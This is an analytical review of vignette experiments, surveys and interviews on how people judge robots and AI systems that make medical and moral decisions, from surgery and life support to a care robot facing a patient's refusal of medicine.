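In the surgery story, a car has hit a boy called Jason, who will probably be paralysed for life. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate.

The machine's average was below the midpoint of 3 every time. The human's average was also below 3 in the three studies where every participant read that a child or children had died, so those participants were not keen on the human either.

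The first surgery and drone stories favoured the human by describing the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the human as having plenty of it. These descriptions don't seem to have mattered much, because when the researchers removed them from the drone story, the gap fell only from 1.28 to 1.12 points.

The gap also persisted when the outcome was good. Participants preferred the doctor by 0.72 points when they read that Jason recovered, compared with 0.90 when he died. In the larger drone study, the gap did not differ reliably between a bad outcome and a fairly good one, in which the strike killed a terrorist and slightly injured some civilians.

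Bigman and Gray reasonably conclude that people do not object to machines merely because they expect them to decide badly. But one success doesn't show that a machine will decide well next time, and a participant could be glad that Jason recovered and still think that HealthComp got lucky. The studies also included no trivial decisions for comparison, so they can't show whether people object to machines making moral decisions in particular or important decisions of any kind.

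### Perceived mind as an explanation

Bigman and Gray think that people see machines as unfit to decide partly because machines seem to lack a mind. They asked participants how much the decision-maker could think (plan, communicate, reason) and feel (pain, fear, happiness). In the parole study, the computer averaged 2.73 out of 5 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, while the human committee averaged 3.88 and 3.70.

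The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap between human and machine could be statistically accounted for by the ratings of mind. The ratings accounted for about 60% of the gap in the parole study and about three quarters in the larger drone study. In the other studies that measured mind, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because almost everyone gave the machine close to the lowest possible score for feeling. The score therefore mostly reflects whether a participant had read about a machine or a person. This makes it hard to separate the effect of being unable to feel from that of other differences between machines and people, such as whether anyone can hold the decision-maker to account. Bigman and Gray did not measure accountability, although it is an important part of the view that grave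 decisions belong to people.

Experiments that directly vary how much mind people perceive are more informative. In one, 485 people read about a human colonel who decided on a risky drone strike. His acceptability averaged 3.24 when he was described as having a high capacity for feeling and 2.76 when he was given a low one. Varying his capacity for thinking made a similar difference. So perceived mind seems to matter, at least for humans. But even with a low capacity for feeling, the colonel scored roughly a point higher than the computer in the other drone studies, which suggests that perceived mind isn't the whole explanation.

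Giving the machine more apparent feeling did not make it much more acceptable. Bigman and Gray had 240 people listen to a recording of HealthComp, which either spoke in a flat voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and claimed to have them. The expressive version raised the rating for feeling from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that an emotional machine unsettled people, which cancelled out any benefit. Participants may also not have believed that HealthComp had emotions, since 1.95 is still a low score.

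Adding an emotional voice may be a mistake when the stakes are high. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, people in a more recent study attributed more moral and emotional capacity to a competent-sounding chatbot than to a warm one in severe situations, but preferred the warm one in milder situations. However, the study examined how people see a chatbot's mind, not whether they would let it decide.

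### Machines with a better record

The machine's expertise made a large difference in one of Bigman and Gray's experiments and almost none in another. In the first, 201 people chose whether a doctor or a computer system, HealthComp, should decide about a patient's surgery. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose HealthComp. When its rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose it.

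Most people probably don't regard such decisions as inherently human, since a better success rate changed so many minds. The 28% who still chose the doctor may hold something closer to that view, because they accepted five times the failure rate to keep a human in charge.

In the second experiment, each participant rated only one decision-maker, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. A success rate of 95% did not reliably improve the ratings of either the doctor or the computer. HealthComp with a 95% success rate averaged 2.63, slightly below the 2.94 of a doctor with the average rate, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.067).

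This is probably because people notice a difference in success rates when they see two options side by side, but don't know how to judge a single figure. A patient who meets only a hospital's robot is more like someone who sees a single figure.

A success rate also depends on people agreeing on what counts as success. They can easily agree when a boy either recovers or dies, but in the Karlsruhe triage case, visitors disagreed about whether anyone should rank the patients at all. Myers and Everett similarly point out in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that greater intelligence does not necessarily make a machine more moral.

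### Leaving the last word to a doctor

To test an advisory role, Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's surgery. Sixty-four chose Dr Jones with advice from HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones alone, and 4 chose HealthComp. Nearly everyone wanted a human to decide, but about two thirds accepted a computer as an adviser. Bigman and Gray call the study relatively inconclusive. It was small, and participants didn't know what HealthComp would recommend or how good its advice was.

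Laakasuo and colleagues examined the same arrangement in more detail, in eight experiments with 5,837 participants. In their main story, set in 2051, a man has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will most likely never regain consciousness. A human doctor or a "robot physician" either turns off his life support or keeps it on. Participants rated their approval of the decision on six statements, from 1 to 7.

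People generally approved more of turning the life support off than of keeping Andy alive, but they approved less when the robot turned it off than when the human did. The difference was 0.76 points in a sample of 628 English speakers and 0.52 points in a Czech sample of 301. When the decision was to keep Andy alive, there was no reliable difference in approval between the robot and the human.

The next two experiments split the work between an adviser and a decision-maker, who always turned the life support off. Participants read about two humans, an AI advising a human, or an AI advising a robot. Approval was highest for the all-human team and lowest for the all-machine team, with a gap of 0.81 points among 285 Finnish speakers and 1.04 points among 401 English speakers.

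The all-human team also received higher approval than the other two teams taken together, by 0.57 and 0.77 points. The researchers did not report a separate test of the AI advising a human, the most relevant arrangement here. But if these figures are simple differences between averages, approval of that team was about 0.3 points below the all-human team in the Finnish sample and 0.5 points below in the English-speaking one, so giving a human the final say recovered roughly half of the approval lost to full automation.

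A further experiment, with 1,154 participants, added a case in which a human advised a robot, and had everyone judge both turning the life support off and keeping it on. Approval of turning it off again fell as machines took over more of the process, while approval of keeping it on stayed about the same. The source of the advice affected approval only of turning it off.

When the researchers pooled their experiments, an AI adviser lowered approval by 0.13 standard deviations compared with a human adviser. The effect is small but consistent with Starr and colleagues' finding that people blame a robot for bad advice even when a human makes the decision. The moderate version of the view therefore gets some support, since people seem to prefer a human decision-maker to full automation. But they still care where the recommendation came from when a human has the final say.

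### Where the gap disappeared

Laakasuo and colleagues report one condition, besides keeping Andy alive, in which people did not clearly prefer the human. In an experiment with 830 participants, an elderly, terminally ill patient is conscious, feels that he is suffocating, and repeatedly asks to die. The doctor, human or robot, either withholds a respirator, withdraws one, gives pain relief that also kills him, or gives drugs intended to end his life. The difference between human and robot was statistically significant for every action except withdrawing the respirator.

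The paper's abstract says the gap also disappeared for a lethal injection, but the results show it remained when the doctor gave drugs to end the patient's life.

The researchers suggest that the patient's consciousness and his request may explain the exception. That seems doubtful, because he was conscious and asking to die in all four versions, and the gap remained in three of them. The exception also may not be real. The estimated gap for withdrawal was 0.29 points (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.70), so the true gap could be as large as the one in the Czech sample. The researchers also dropped one of their six statements after seeing odd results for it.

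The result for keeping Andy alive is more convincing, since it appeared in three experiments. One explanation, which the researchers credit to a reviewer, is that people prefer caution when they doubt a machine's prognosis. A patient on life support can still wake up if the machine is wrong. Keeping him alive also lets a human make the decision later. Someone who believes that grave decisions belong to people could therefore approve of a robot that declines to end a life.

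### Competence and explanations

If people doubt the robot's prognosis, describing it as competent should make them more accepting of its decision. Laakasuo and colleagues tested this by telling 1,089 participants that the human or robot doctor either worked with great precision and was praised by colleagues, or constantly made mistakes. When both doctors were described as competent, participants approved about equally of their decisions to turn off life support (a difference of 0.15 points, p = 0.19).

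But a gap of 0.47 points now appeared for keeping life support on, where earlier experiments had found none. Perceived incompetence may therefore explain why people dislike a robot ending a life, but competence did not make them treat the two doctors alike. The researchers say no existing theory predicts which decisions will produce a gap. They describe the whole series as exploratory because none of their preregistered hypotheses held consistently.

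The last experiment tested whether it helps if an AI's decisions are easy to explain. The 1,097 participants read about an AI that decided to turn off a patient's life support and did so. It made the decision using either a method that is easy to explain, such as a decision tree, or one that isn't, such as a deep neural network. The AI's past accuracy varied between 77% and 97%.

Participants found the first kind of method much easier to understand, but it raised their approval by only 0.21 points on the 7-point scale, the same effect as about 12 percentage points of extra accuracy. The experiment included no human doctor, so it can't show how much of the gap between humans and machines comes from poor explanations. It suggests, though, that a technical account of an algorithm adds little to approval. The physicians who wanted intelligible reasons were probably asking instead why this patient's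 life support should end.

### How far the two papers conflict

Most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose a doctor advised by a computer over a doctor working alone. Laakasuo and colleagues found that an AI adviser lowered approval compared with a human one. Both findings can be true, because someone could prefer two doctors to a doctor with a computer, and a doctor with a computer to one doctor alone.

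The advice also differed. HealthComp's recommendation was unknown and might have led to an operation that would let a boy walk again, whereas the AI in Andy's case recommended letting him die.

People approved equally of robots and humans that kept Andy alive, which raises a more serious doubt about how general the objection to machines is. If people think that a machine should not be deciding at all, one might expect them to approve less of whatever it decides. Laakasuo and colleagues take this kind of pattern as evidence that perceived mind is not a full explanation.

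Bigman and Gray asked who should decide, while Laakasuo and colleagues asked about a decision already made, and people can answer those questions differently without contradicting themselves. The results would conflict only if people gave incompatible answers to the two questions about the same story, and neither team asked both.

The difference in measures may also explain why competence helped more in one paper than in the other. A robot with a good reputation got as much approval as a competent human for turning off life support, while a 95% success rate barely improved people's judgements of HealthComp unless they could compare it directly with the doctor's. Perhaps people can think a skilled machine's decision is right without accepting that the machine should make it. This is speculative, since the stories and samples also differed.

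### Advice that people distrust but follow

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) examined advice alone in four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read moral dilemmas and then a recommendation from a human expert or an AI. In one dilemma, people hiding from enemy soldiers must decide whether to smother a crying baby that would give them away.

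Participants trusted the AI less than the human even when both gave the same advice. They were also less willing to rely on it for other issues, and would blame a person more for following its advice. This blame could undermine the use of machines as advisers, because it gives people with the final say a reason to reject good advice. A doctor may be blamed more for accepting a machine's recommendation than for taking the same advice from a colleague.

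Even participants who agreed with the AI's recommendation expected to agree with it less often in future than they would with a human. They apparently saw its good advice as more of a fluke than a human's, which may be why a good outcome did so little to improve judgements of HealthComp.

Participants also expected AI to be utilitarian, recommending whatever produces the most good overall, even if that harms someone. In one study, 48.5% thought the adviser most likely to be an AI was the one that always recommended killing one person to save more. Participants tended to distrust such advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises this as distrust of AI, particularly when its advice is utilitarian, but participants distrusted human utilitarians as well. In the second study, after the researchers accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice,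 recommending harm reduced trust in human advisers more than in AI advisers.

The distrust was moderate. Average trust in the AI was above the midpoint of the scale, and the gap in trust between human and AI was about 0.3 standard deviations in the second study. Most of Bigman and Gray's comparisons of who should decide showed gaps of 0.6 to 1.6 standard deviations. The studies used different countries and stories, but people seem to object less to machines advising than to machines deciding.

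People can be swayed by an AI's advice even when they trust it less than a human's. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave participants advice from a large language model on everyday choices between their own interests and other people's. The researchers told some participants that a human philosopher had written it. Participants rated the human as more trustworthy, but the advice changed their answers equally in both cases.

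In a second study, participants used a real language model that had earlier given either sensible or poor advice, and the quality of its earlier advice did not affect how persuasive it was. In a third study, giving good reasons was no more persuasive than giving none, although absurd reasons may have put people off.

A human final say may therefore be a weaker safeguard than the public imagines, if the person tends to adopt whatever the machine recommends. But these dilemmas were low-stakes, and the participants had no professional duty to anyone. A doctor deciding whether to end life support would probably examine the advice more carefully.

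### From computers to social robots

Most of this evidence comes from studies of machines without bodies. Bigman and Gray used computer programs throughout, Myers and Everett described AI advisers in text, and Landes and colleagues used language models. The life-support experiments had a "robot physician" as the decision-maker, which is closer to a social robot, but the adviser was an AI system.

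The results probably apply best to cases like the hospital triage in Karlsruhe, where a computer could make the choice equally well, so NAO's body adds little to the task. They apply poorly to Pepper and the child in traffic, where the robot doesn't choose between lives and no human has time to approve a recommendation.

Bigman and Gray's participants rated machines in 2018 or earlier, before chatbots such as ChatGPT made talking to a computer ordinary. People who now ask an AI for advice may rate it as more capable of thinking, and might be more willing to let it decide.

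A humanoid body could shift the judgement in either direction. It may make a robot seem more capable of feeling, a quality that helped Colonel Jones, or it may unsettle people, as Bigman and Gray suspect HealthComp's emotional voice did. People in the mine experiments judged a stationary AI differently from a mechanical-looking robot, so findings about one kind of machine may not apply to another.

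## The view that the affected person's choice comes first

On this view, a robot goes wrong mainly by overruling the person affected. A patient offered a pill may care less about whether a robot or a human is offering it than about whether she has to swallow it. If she refuses, the robot should yield, even if a doctor has told it to make sure she takes the medicine.

The view puts a patient's autonomy above beneficence, her carers' duty to help her, even when she refuses a medicine that could help. Laakasuo and colleagues point out that an untreated illness can leave people less able to look after themselves, so overruling a patient now may give her more autonomy later. But that argument could justify forcing almost any useful treatment on her.

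If the public puts the affected person's choice first, people should object to forced treatment about equally whether a robot or a human carries it out. Experiments in Finland and online contradict this prediction. A later study in Brazil and Portugal, in which nobody used force, is consistent with the view.

### Interviews in Finnish care homes

Between October 2017 and June 2018, an anthropologist interviewed care-home residents aged 69 to 97 who had heard a story about a robot nurse medicating a patient by force. Most reacted with aversion or fear. The patient's loss of autonomy was the main thing that upset them, and many thought about it so intensely that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Residents who still managed most of their daily activities felt more threatened than a few who needed the most care.

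The interviewer also asked participants how they would feel if a human nurse had done the same thing, and they disagreed. Some thought it would be worse, because a human would know she was violating the patient's autonomy. Many others said the patient could at least ask a human nurse for her reasons or appeal to her empathy. One 73-year-old woman pointed out that a human nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant.

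The robot bothered these residents partly because nobody could negotiate with it. A robot that explained the order and took the patient's objections back to the doctor might bother them less.

About two thirds of the residents held the supervising doctor or the robot's programmer responsible. When they imagined a human nurse, about half held the nurse responsible, though they still saw the doctor as highly responsible.

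The interviews are good evidence that loss of autonomy frightens people who live in care. But the residents heard only the version with force, so the interviews can't show how they would have judged a robot that accepted the refusal.

### Four experiments on a doctor's order

Laakasuo and colleagues then ran four experiments with the story, set in 2035, of the human or robot nurse who either obeys a doctor's order to medicate a patient by force or respects the patient's refusal. The nurse knows that the medicine is not absolutely necessary.

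The researchers show the average approval for each version only in a graph, but they give the differences between averages as numbers on the 7-point scale. The table shows how many points higher approval was for the human than for the robot when the nurse used force.

| Experiment | Participants | What else varied | Human–robot gap for forced treatment | Size of the interaction (partial eta squared) |
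| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, in a library in Espoo | 135 | Nothing | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Second, online | 981 | The nurse's competence | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not | 0.02 |
| Third, in a library in Helsinki | 267 | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.56 if the patient lived, 0.70 if not | 0.03 |
| Fourth, online | 500 | Whether the supervising doctor was a human or an AI | 1.44 as printed, but probably about 0.7 | 0.06 |

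In all four experiments, people approved less of a robot nurse than of a human nurse for forcing treatment on a patient. When the nurse respected the patient's refusal, people generally approved of both about equally. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the nurse being a robot depends on the nurse's decision.

Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that an effect explains, after excluding variation explained by the other effects in the analysis. The values of 0.02 to 0.06 are fairly small because they cover both decisions, and the gap appears mainly for one of them. For forced treatment alone, the gap was between 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations, judging by the test statistics.

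The reported gap of 1.44 in the fourth experiment is hard to believe because, given the test statistic reported with it, people's ratings would have had to vary about twice as much as in the other experiments. The researchers may have added the gaps under the human doctor and the AI doctor instead of averaging them, in which case the correct figure would be about 0.72.

The participant totals don't match either. The abstract gives 2,150 for the four experiments, but the samples in the results table add up to 1,883. The difference of 267 is the size of the third experiment's sample, so the researchers probably counted it twice.

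The total may instead include an experiment from an earlier draft. *Expectations towards the Morality of Robots* (Wasielewska, 2021) lists the samples in a 2019 preprint of the same work, and one of them seems to be missing from the published article. The list gives that experiment 26 participants, 149 of them women, which must be a misprint. The preprint's total implies 263 participants, and adding them would give 2,146, close to the stated total but not equal to it. The error doesn't affect the results, but if the researchers did drop an experiment, its findings would be useful to know.

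### Why the robot loses more by using force

If people cared only about whether the nurse overruled the patient, using force should have cost the human as much approval as it cost the robot. It cost the human much less. The published test statistics imply that forcing treatment, compared with respecting the refusal, lowered approval of the robot by roughly 0.8 to 1.6 points and approval of the human by only 0.1 to 0.5. (These estimates assume that the groups in each experiment were about equal in size.)

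*Do Cute Nursing Robots Get a Free Pass?*, a master's thesis (Lukin, 2020), gives a similar figure for the robot. It apparently uses the same 135 library visitors with a longer scale of 16 statements, on which the robot that used force scored 1.10 points worse than the robot that didn't.

The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than this view, that people especially dislike being overruled by a robot. The University of Helsinki's *Can robots have morals?* makes the stronger claim that people accepted forced medication from the human nurse but found it unacceptable from the robot. The differences in approval don't establish that, because people can rate one nurse above another while disapproving of both.

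### Competence, outcome and an automated chain of command

The second experiment tested whether doubts about a robot nurse's skill explain the gap in approval between human and robot nurses for forced treatment. The story described the nurse either as precise and praised by colleagues or as constantly making mistakes. Competent nurses got more approval, but the gap was nearly the same in both versions, so doubts about skill don't seem to explain it. However, describing a robot doctor as competent closed the gap for turning off life support.

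Participants in the experiment did not always prefer that a refusal be respected. They approved of the incompetent human nurse 0.35 points more when she obeyed the doctor and used force than when she disobeyed. This is understandable, since a nurse who keeps making mistakes is in a poor position to overrule a doctor. But participants did not apply the same reasoning to the incompetent robot, and the researchers can't say why.

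In an additional experiment with 403 people recruited through Finnish student unions, colleagues in the story either liked or disliked the nurse. Participants again preferred the disliked human nurse to obey. Across all versions of the story, they had no reliable preference for respecting the refusal over using force.

In the third experiment, the patient either stayed in the same health or died of a sudden illness the next day. The story did not connect the death to the nurse's decision, but participants approved less of whatever the nurse had done if the patient died. In both cases, they approved less of forced treatment by a robot than by a human, so they weren't judging the robot more harshly merely because they expected it to do more damage.

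According to the University of Helsinki, participants also held the human nurse more responsible than the robot for the patient's death. So people can judge a robot's action more harshly than a human's and still hold the robot less responsible.

The fourth experiment replaced the doctor with an AI in half of the stories. This did not widen the gap between judgements of robot and human nurses, although a dislike of automation itself should have widened it. Participants approved more of respecting the patient's refusal when the order came from an AI, and most of all when the nurse who disobeyed was a robot.

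The researchers report no significant difference between robot and human for respecting the refusal in this experiment, but their other test statistics imply that the robot did somewhat better. If so, people may actively like a robot that stands up for a patient.

### The robot that defers is the one people condemn

In this story, participants approved least of the robot that deferred to the doctor and held the patient to the treatment. They preferred the robot that disobeyed the doctor and yielded to the patient. A general rule that robots should obey the human in charge would therefore produce the behaviour participants liked least, even though deferring to a human expert sounds cautious.

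This is also a problem for the idea that a machine's involvement is acceptable if a human has the final say. In three of the experiments, and in half of the stories in the fourth, a human doctor had already decided that the patient must take the medicine. Participants still judged the robot more harshly than a human nurse carrying out the same order.

However, the obedient robot both deferred and used force, and participants may have objected only to the force. A robot that told the doctor about the refusal and waited would also be deferring, but none of the experiments included one. In addition, the robot in the story "calculates" that it is better to obey, so participants may not have seen it as merely following orders.

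The ratings are also hard to interpret because respecting the patient always meant defying the doctor. They could reflect a liking for robots that question orders as much as concern for the patient's freedom. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge this and point to earlier military experiments in which people blamed a robot less than a human pilot for disobeying an order to launch a missile strike. A story in which the doctor tells the nurse to respect the refusal, and the nurse uses force anyway, would help separate these explanations.

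### A refusal without force

Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, adapted the Finnish story but removed the use of force. Mrs M., who is receiving care at home, refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. The nurse, human or robot, explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. The story ends with the nurse saying either that she respects the decision or that she does not accept it and Mrs M. will have to take the medicine.

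The researchers collected answers online in early 2021, mostly from Brazilians and Portuguese recruited through social networks and acquaintances. They excluded people who skipped most questions or failed an attention check, leaving 524 of the original 841 participants. Each judged one version of the story on scales from 1 to 7. The averages below combine responses about the human and the robot, adjusted for characteristics such as education.

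| Rating | Nurse respects the refusal | Nurse insists | Partial eta squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 | 0.082 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 | 0.246 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 | 0.016 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 | 0.013 |

Soares and colleagues predicted that people would accept the human's behaviour more than the robot's, but found no reliable difference overall (p = 0.375) and no sign that the effect of insisting depended on who did it. The robot that insisted averaged 4.54, the same as the combined figure for both nurses. The sample was large enough that the study would very probably have detected a gap of half a point or more, as found in the earlier experiments.

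Participants did hold the human nurse more responsible for her decision than the robot nurse (4.44 against 3.30), and they found her slightly warmer (4.28 against 3.98).

The most natural explanation for the lack of a gap is that the robot did not use force. A robot that says "you will have to take the medication" has not yet touched anyone, and Mrs M. may still be able to refuse. People may fear physical force from a robot in particular, because the robot might misjudge its strength or fail to stop when the patient is in distress.

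But the researchers changed several other things. Mrs M. is at home instead of in involuntary hospital treatment, no doctor gives an order on the spot, and the participants came from different countries. Both versions also say that the nurse follows medical instructions programmed through an AI system, which could have made the human nurse seem more like a machine. This explanation seems weak, because the gap persisted in the earlier story when a human nurse took orders from an AI.

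### Warmer, but less competent and trustworthy

The nurse who respected the refusal seemed much warmer than the one who insisted, but slightly less competent and trustworthy. Soares and colleagues suggest that people connect competence and trust with being rational and useful, and warmth with feeling. A nurse who gives way has been kind to Mrs M. but has not done the part of the job that involves getting patients to take medicine that would help them.

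The wording of the questions may also have contributed. The researchers measured trustworthiness by asking whether the nurse was reliable, sincere and honest. A nurse who explains why the medicine matters and then accepts the refusal could seem less convinced of her own advice than one who insists. But this doesn't explain why the difference in trustworthiness appeared only when the nurse had described the benefits of the medicine (5.54 for insisting, 5.01 for respecting the refusal), and not when she had warned of the harm.

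Respecting the refusal raised the robot's warmth rating by about 1.5 points and lowered its competence and trust ratings by about 0.3 points each, though both stayed well above the midpoint. A robot that yields may therefore look a little less capable, but these results don't suggest that people would think it useless.

Participants may also have given the nurse who yielded higher acceptance scores partly because they liked her manner, even if they were unsure that she had made the right decision. The statements about acceptance included whether the nurse was "sympathetic" and "nice".

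### Refusing therapy in a Swiss nursing home

People who live or work with patients might be less willing to accept a refusal. Zhong and Schmiedel studied this in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), using interviews and two focus groups with 23 people connected to a Swiss nursing home: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The discussions were about a planned robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk them there.

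All the groups thought that a resident should be free to refuse a session. Everyone except the residents wanted the robot to encourage attendance first, because they saw therapy as part of good care. One relative said that the robot "should motivate but not decide". Therapists said that they normally try at least twice, and that it takes empathy to tell whether another attempt might work. But if the resident still refused, they agreed that the robot should accept it.

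Caregivers were less willing to let residents walk back from therapy alone. Residents wanted to choose whether the robot came with them, but caregivers worried that some would fall or get lost. One said that safety comes first for residents who cannot assess the danger. Zhong and Schmiedel mention an earlier international focus-group study in which older people and carers similarly put autonomy first except when safety was at risk.

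Safety may not have been the caregivers' only reason. Searching for a missing resident takes staff away from others who need them, so the exception also protects limited staff time. That concern is legitimate but separate from the resident's own good, and a robot that refused to let her walk alone could be serving either.

Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot negotiate with the resident, accept her decision, and then notify staff so that they can intervene. The robot would not overrule her, but staff still could, and she may feel that the robot is watching her on their behalf.

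The interviews include people with practical experience, unlike most of the vignette studies, but they come from a single home and include only five residents. Agreement about therapy may also not carry over to medication, because missing a therapy session is usually less serious than going without a needed medicine.

### When illness affects the choice

The case for a robot accepting a person's refusal is strongest when she understands what she is refusing. If a confused patient believes her heart medicine is poison, accepting her refusal does little to respect her wishes, because she might well want the medicine if she knew what it was.

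Soares and colleagues write that, under the international code for nurses, nurses should respect refusals but also consider whether a cognitive or emotional impairment has reduced the patient's capacity to decide. They also cite research in a nursing home suggesting that accepting a harmful wish too readily can amount to negligence.

Neither vignette tests how the public would treat such a case. Soares and colleagues rule it out by stating that Mrs M. has a physical illness and no intellectual or cognitive problems. Laakasuo and colleagues leave it unclear. Their patient is in involuntary treatment, which suggests that someone has already found grounds to treat the patient without consent, but they give no diagnosis and do not say whether the patient understands the decision. Lukin notes that they also do not say whether it would be legal to force the patient to take the medicine.

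The same story also says that the medicine is not absolutely indispensable, which makes yielding easier to approve of. One 83-year-old care-home resident objected to the robot's use of force because the medicine was not indispensable. Participants might have judged differently if the patient had needed it to survive. In a survey that asked about several possible responses to a refusal, judgements varied with the patient's condition, which ranged from mild vision impairment to acute schizophrenia.

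The evidence therefore gives much stronger support for yielding to a capable adult, or to a patient who can manage without the medicine, than for yielding to every refusal. But even if a patient cannot decide for herself, the robot need not decide for her or hold her down. It could leave her alone for the moment and tell someone with the authority to judge her capacity, much as the Swiss therapists wanted it to report a refusal to them.

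## Responses between acting and deferring

When a patient refuses a pill, a nurse can usually do something other than force the patient to take it or hand the matter to a doctor. The nurse can ask again in ten minutes, warn the patient about what may happen, or note the refusal in the file. A robot could do the same, and could also ask for permission before it moves or touches anything. On this view, a robot need not choose between acting and deferring, and should usually start with the mildest response that might work.

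People often suggest such responses themselves. Some visitors in Karlsruhe, for example, wanted NAO to give the fighting children a verbal warning. Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?* quotes a poll respondent who wanted the robot to refuse once or twice, with "caring rhetoric", and then obey.

Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, found a similar preference in 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The 123 participants were older people, relatives and friends who cared for them, and professional carers. They discussed conflicts, such as a user named Louis not wanting his robot to alert his family when he falls, and favoured resolving them through compromise, persuasion and negotiation.

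In a vignette from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a supervisor gives a robot an unsafe order to carry a crate that exceeds the robot's rated capacity. The robot can comply, refuse and explain why, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. The robot nurse in the forced-medication experiments had no option comparable to offering the dolly.

### Twelve responses to Annie

The most detailed evidence comes from a survey by Vanderelst and Willems (2020). They had described its scenario four years earlier in Robohub's *Survey* (2016) and invited readers to answer an early version of the survey. In the scenario, Annie, an elderly woman, lives at home with a robot whose main duty is to keep her safe and well. One day she refuses her medicine. Vanderelst and Willems wanted to know whether people would agree on what the robot may do. If answers varied widely, they wrote, users might have to adjust such robots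 substantially before using them.

In the 2020 survey, 304 people completed a questionnaire on Mechanical Turk. The researchers kept 223 of them, after excluding people who failed a comprehension check or had an internet address that was a duplicate or appeared to be outside the United States. The median age was 34 and the oldest respondent was 67, so few can have been in Annie's position. Few respondents worked in health care.

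The researchers offered two lists of six actions. The table keeps their published order, which runs roughly from mild to severe.

| Actions that may violate privacy | Actions that may violate autonomy |
| --- | --- |
| Take no action | Accept the patient's decision |
| Record the decision in a private file, for authorised people to read in an emergency | Repeat the request |
| Text a trusted person whom the patient has chosen | Refuse other orders until she takes the medicine |
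| Text her doctor | Take away entertainment, such as television and the internet, until she takes it |
| Text people chosen by the doctor, from a list she can't change | Restrict where she can move, for example by blocking the doorway |
| Text people on a list for notification in case of problems, which she can't change | Restrain her and give the medicine by force |

Respondents ranked the actions in each list by how much they violate privacy or autonomy. They then read eight versions of the story in random order and ticked every action they considered permissible in each.

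The versions differed in the illness that Annie would develop without the medicine. Each illness has a disability weight, a published measure of severity on which 0 is full health and 1 is equivalent to death. From mildest to most severe, the illnesses were slightly impaired vision (0.003), a mild anxiety disorder (0.030), severe neck pain (0.229), severe diarrhoea (0.247), migraine (0.441), severe Parkinson's disease (0.574), severe depression (0.658) and acute schizophrenia (0.778). None was fatal. In the story, Annie would definitely fall ill, whereas a real patient who skips a pill usually faces only a risk.

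### How far respondents agreed

Vanderelst and Willems measured agreement on the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings show no common pattern and 1 when they are identical. If *m* people rank *n* items without ties, the formula is

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

*S* is the sum of the squared differences between each item's rank total and the average rank total. It is large when people agree, because some items get low ranks and others high ones, and small when they disagree, because the totals are all similar.

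Suppose three people rank four actions from least (1) to most (4) invasive:

| | Repeat the request | Turn off the television | Block the doorway | Restrain her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Cleo | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

The average sum is 7.5, so *S* = 12.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 20.25 = 35, and *W* = (12 × 35) / (9 × 60) ≈ 0.78. If all three had given Ana's ranking, the sums would have been 3, 6, 9 and 12, so *S* would have been 45 and *W* would have been 1.

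In the survey, W was 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy. With 223 respondents, W is almost the same as the average correlation between two people's rankings. So two randomly chosen respondents would usually have fairly similar autonomy rankings, but their privacy rankings would often differ considerably. Vanderelst and Willems call the agreement mediocre in both cases.

The gap between the two values may partly reflect the lists of actions. Almost anyone can see that restraining Annie is more invasive than asking her again. But four of the six privacy actions are text messages, and it is much less obvious whether a text to her doctor is more invasive than one to a friend.

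Kendall's W also measures only agreement about how invasive the actions are, and people who agree on that may still disagree about when a robot may take them. To test whether the different rankings explained the different views on permissibility, the researchers sorted each respondent's answers by that person's own ranking. Agreement did not improve, so respondents seem to disagree about how much intrusion Annie's health justifies, not only about which actions intrude most.

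### Five rules, and how well they follow

With twelve actions and eight illnesses, there were 96 combinations to judge. In about half of them, more than 75% of respondents agreed that the action was permissible or that it wasn't. Vanderelst and Willems derived five rules for their imaginary robot:

1. It should always repeat the request.
2. It should never restrain a person.
3. It should always take some action if the patient has acute schizophrenia.
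4. If the condition is severe, it should record the decision and inform the doctor, a trusted person or both.
5. It should never constrain the autonomy of someone with a less severe condition.

The researchers were looking for rules that nearly everyone accepts, but even with 75% agreement, up to a quarter of respondents may disagree.

The rules against restraint and against doing nothing in cases of schizophrenia follow fairly directly from the answers, because respondents judged those responses unacceptable. The answers support the rules about repeating the request and informing someone less directly, because respondents ticked what a robot *may* do, and someone who would allow it to text the doctor doesn't necessarily think it must.

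Respondents judged repeating the request more acceptable overall than accepting the refusal. This counts against a robot that gives up at once, but not against one that asks again and then accepts the answer. The survey can't show how many people would want a robot to do the latter, because respondents judged each action separately. They also weren't asked how many times the robot should repeat the request or what it should try next.

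Respondents disagreed most about the middle of the range:

- For the milder conditions, they were split on small intrusions into privacy.
- For the most severe conditions, they were split on the most invasive privacy actions.
- They were also split on which restrictions of autonomy are acceptable for Parkinson's disease, depression and schizophrenia.
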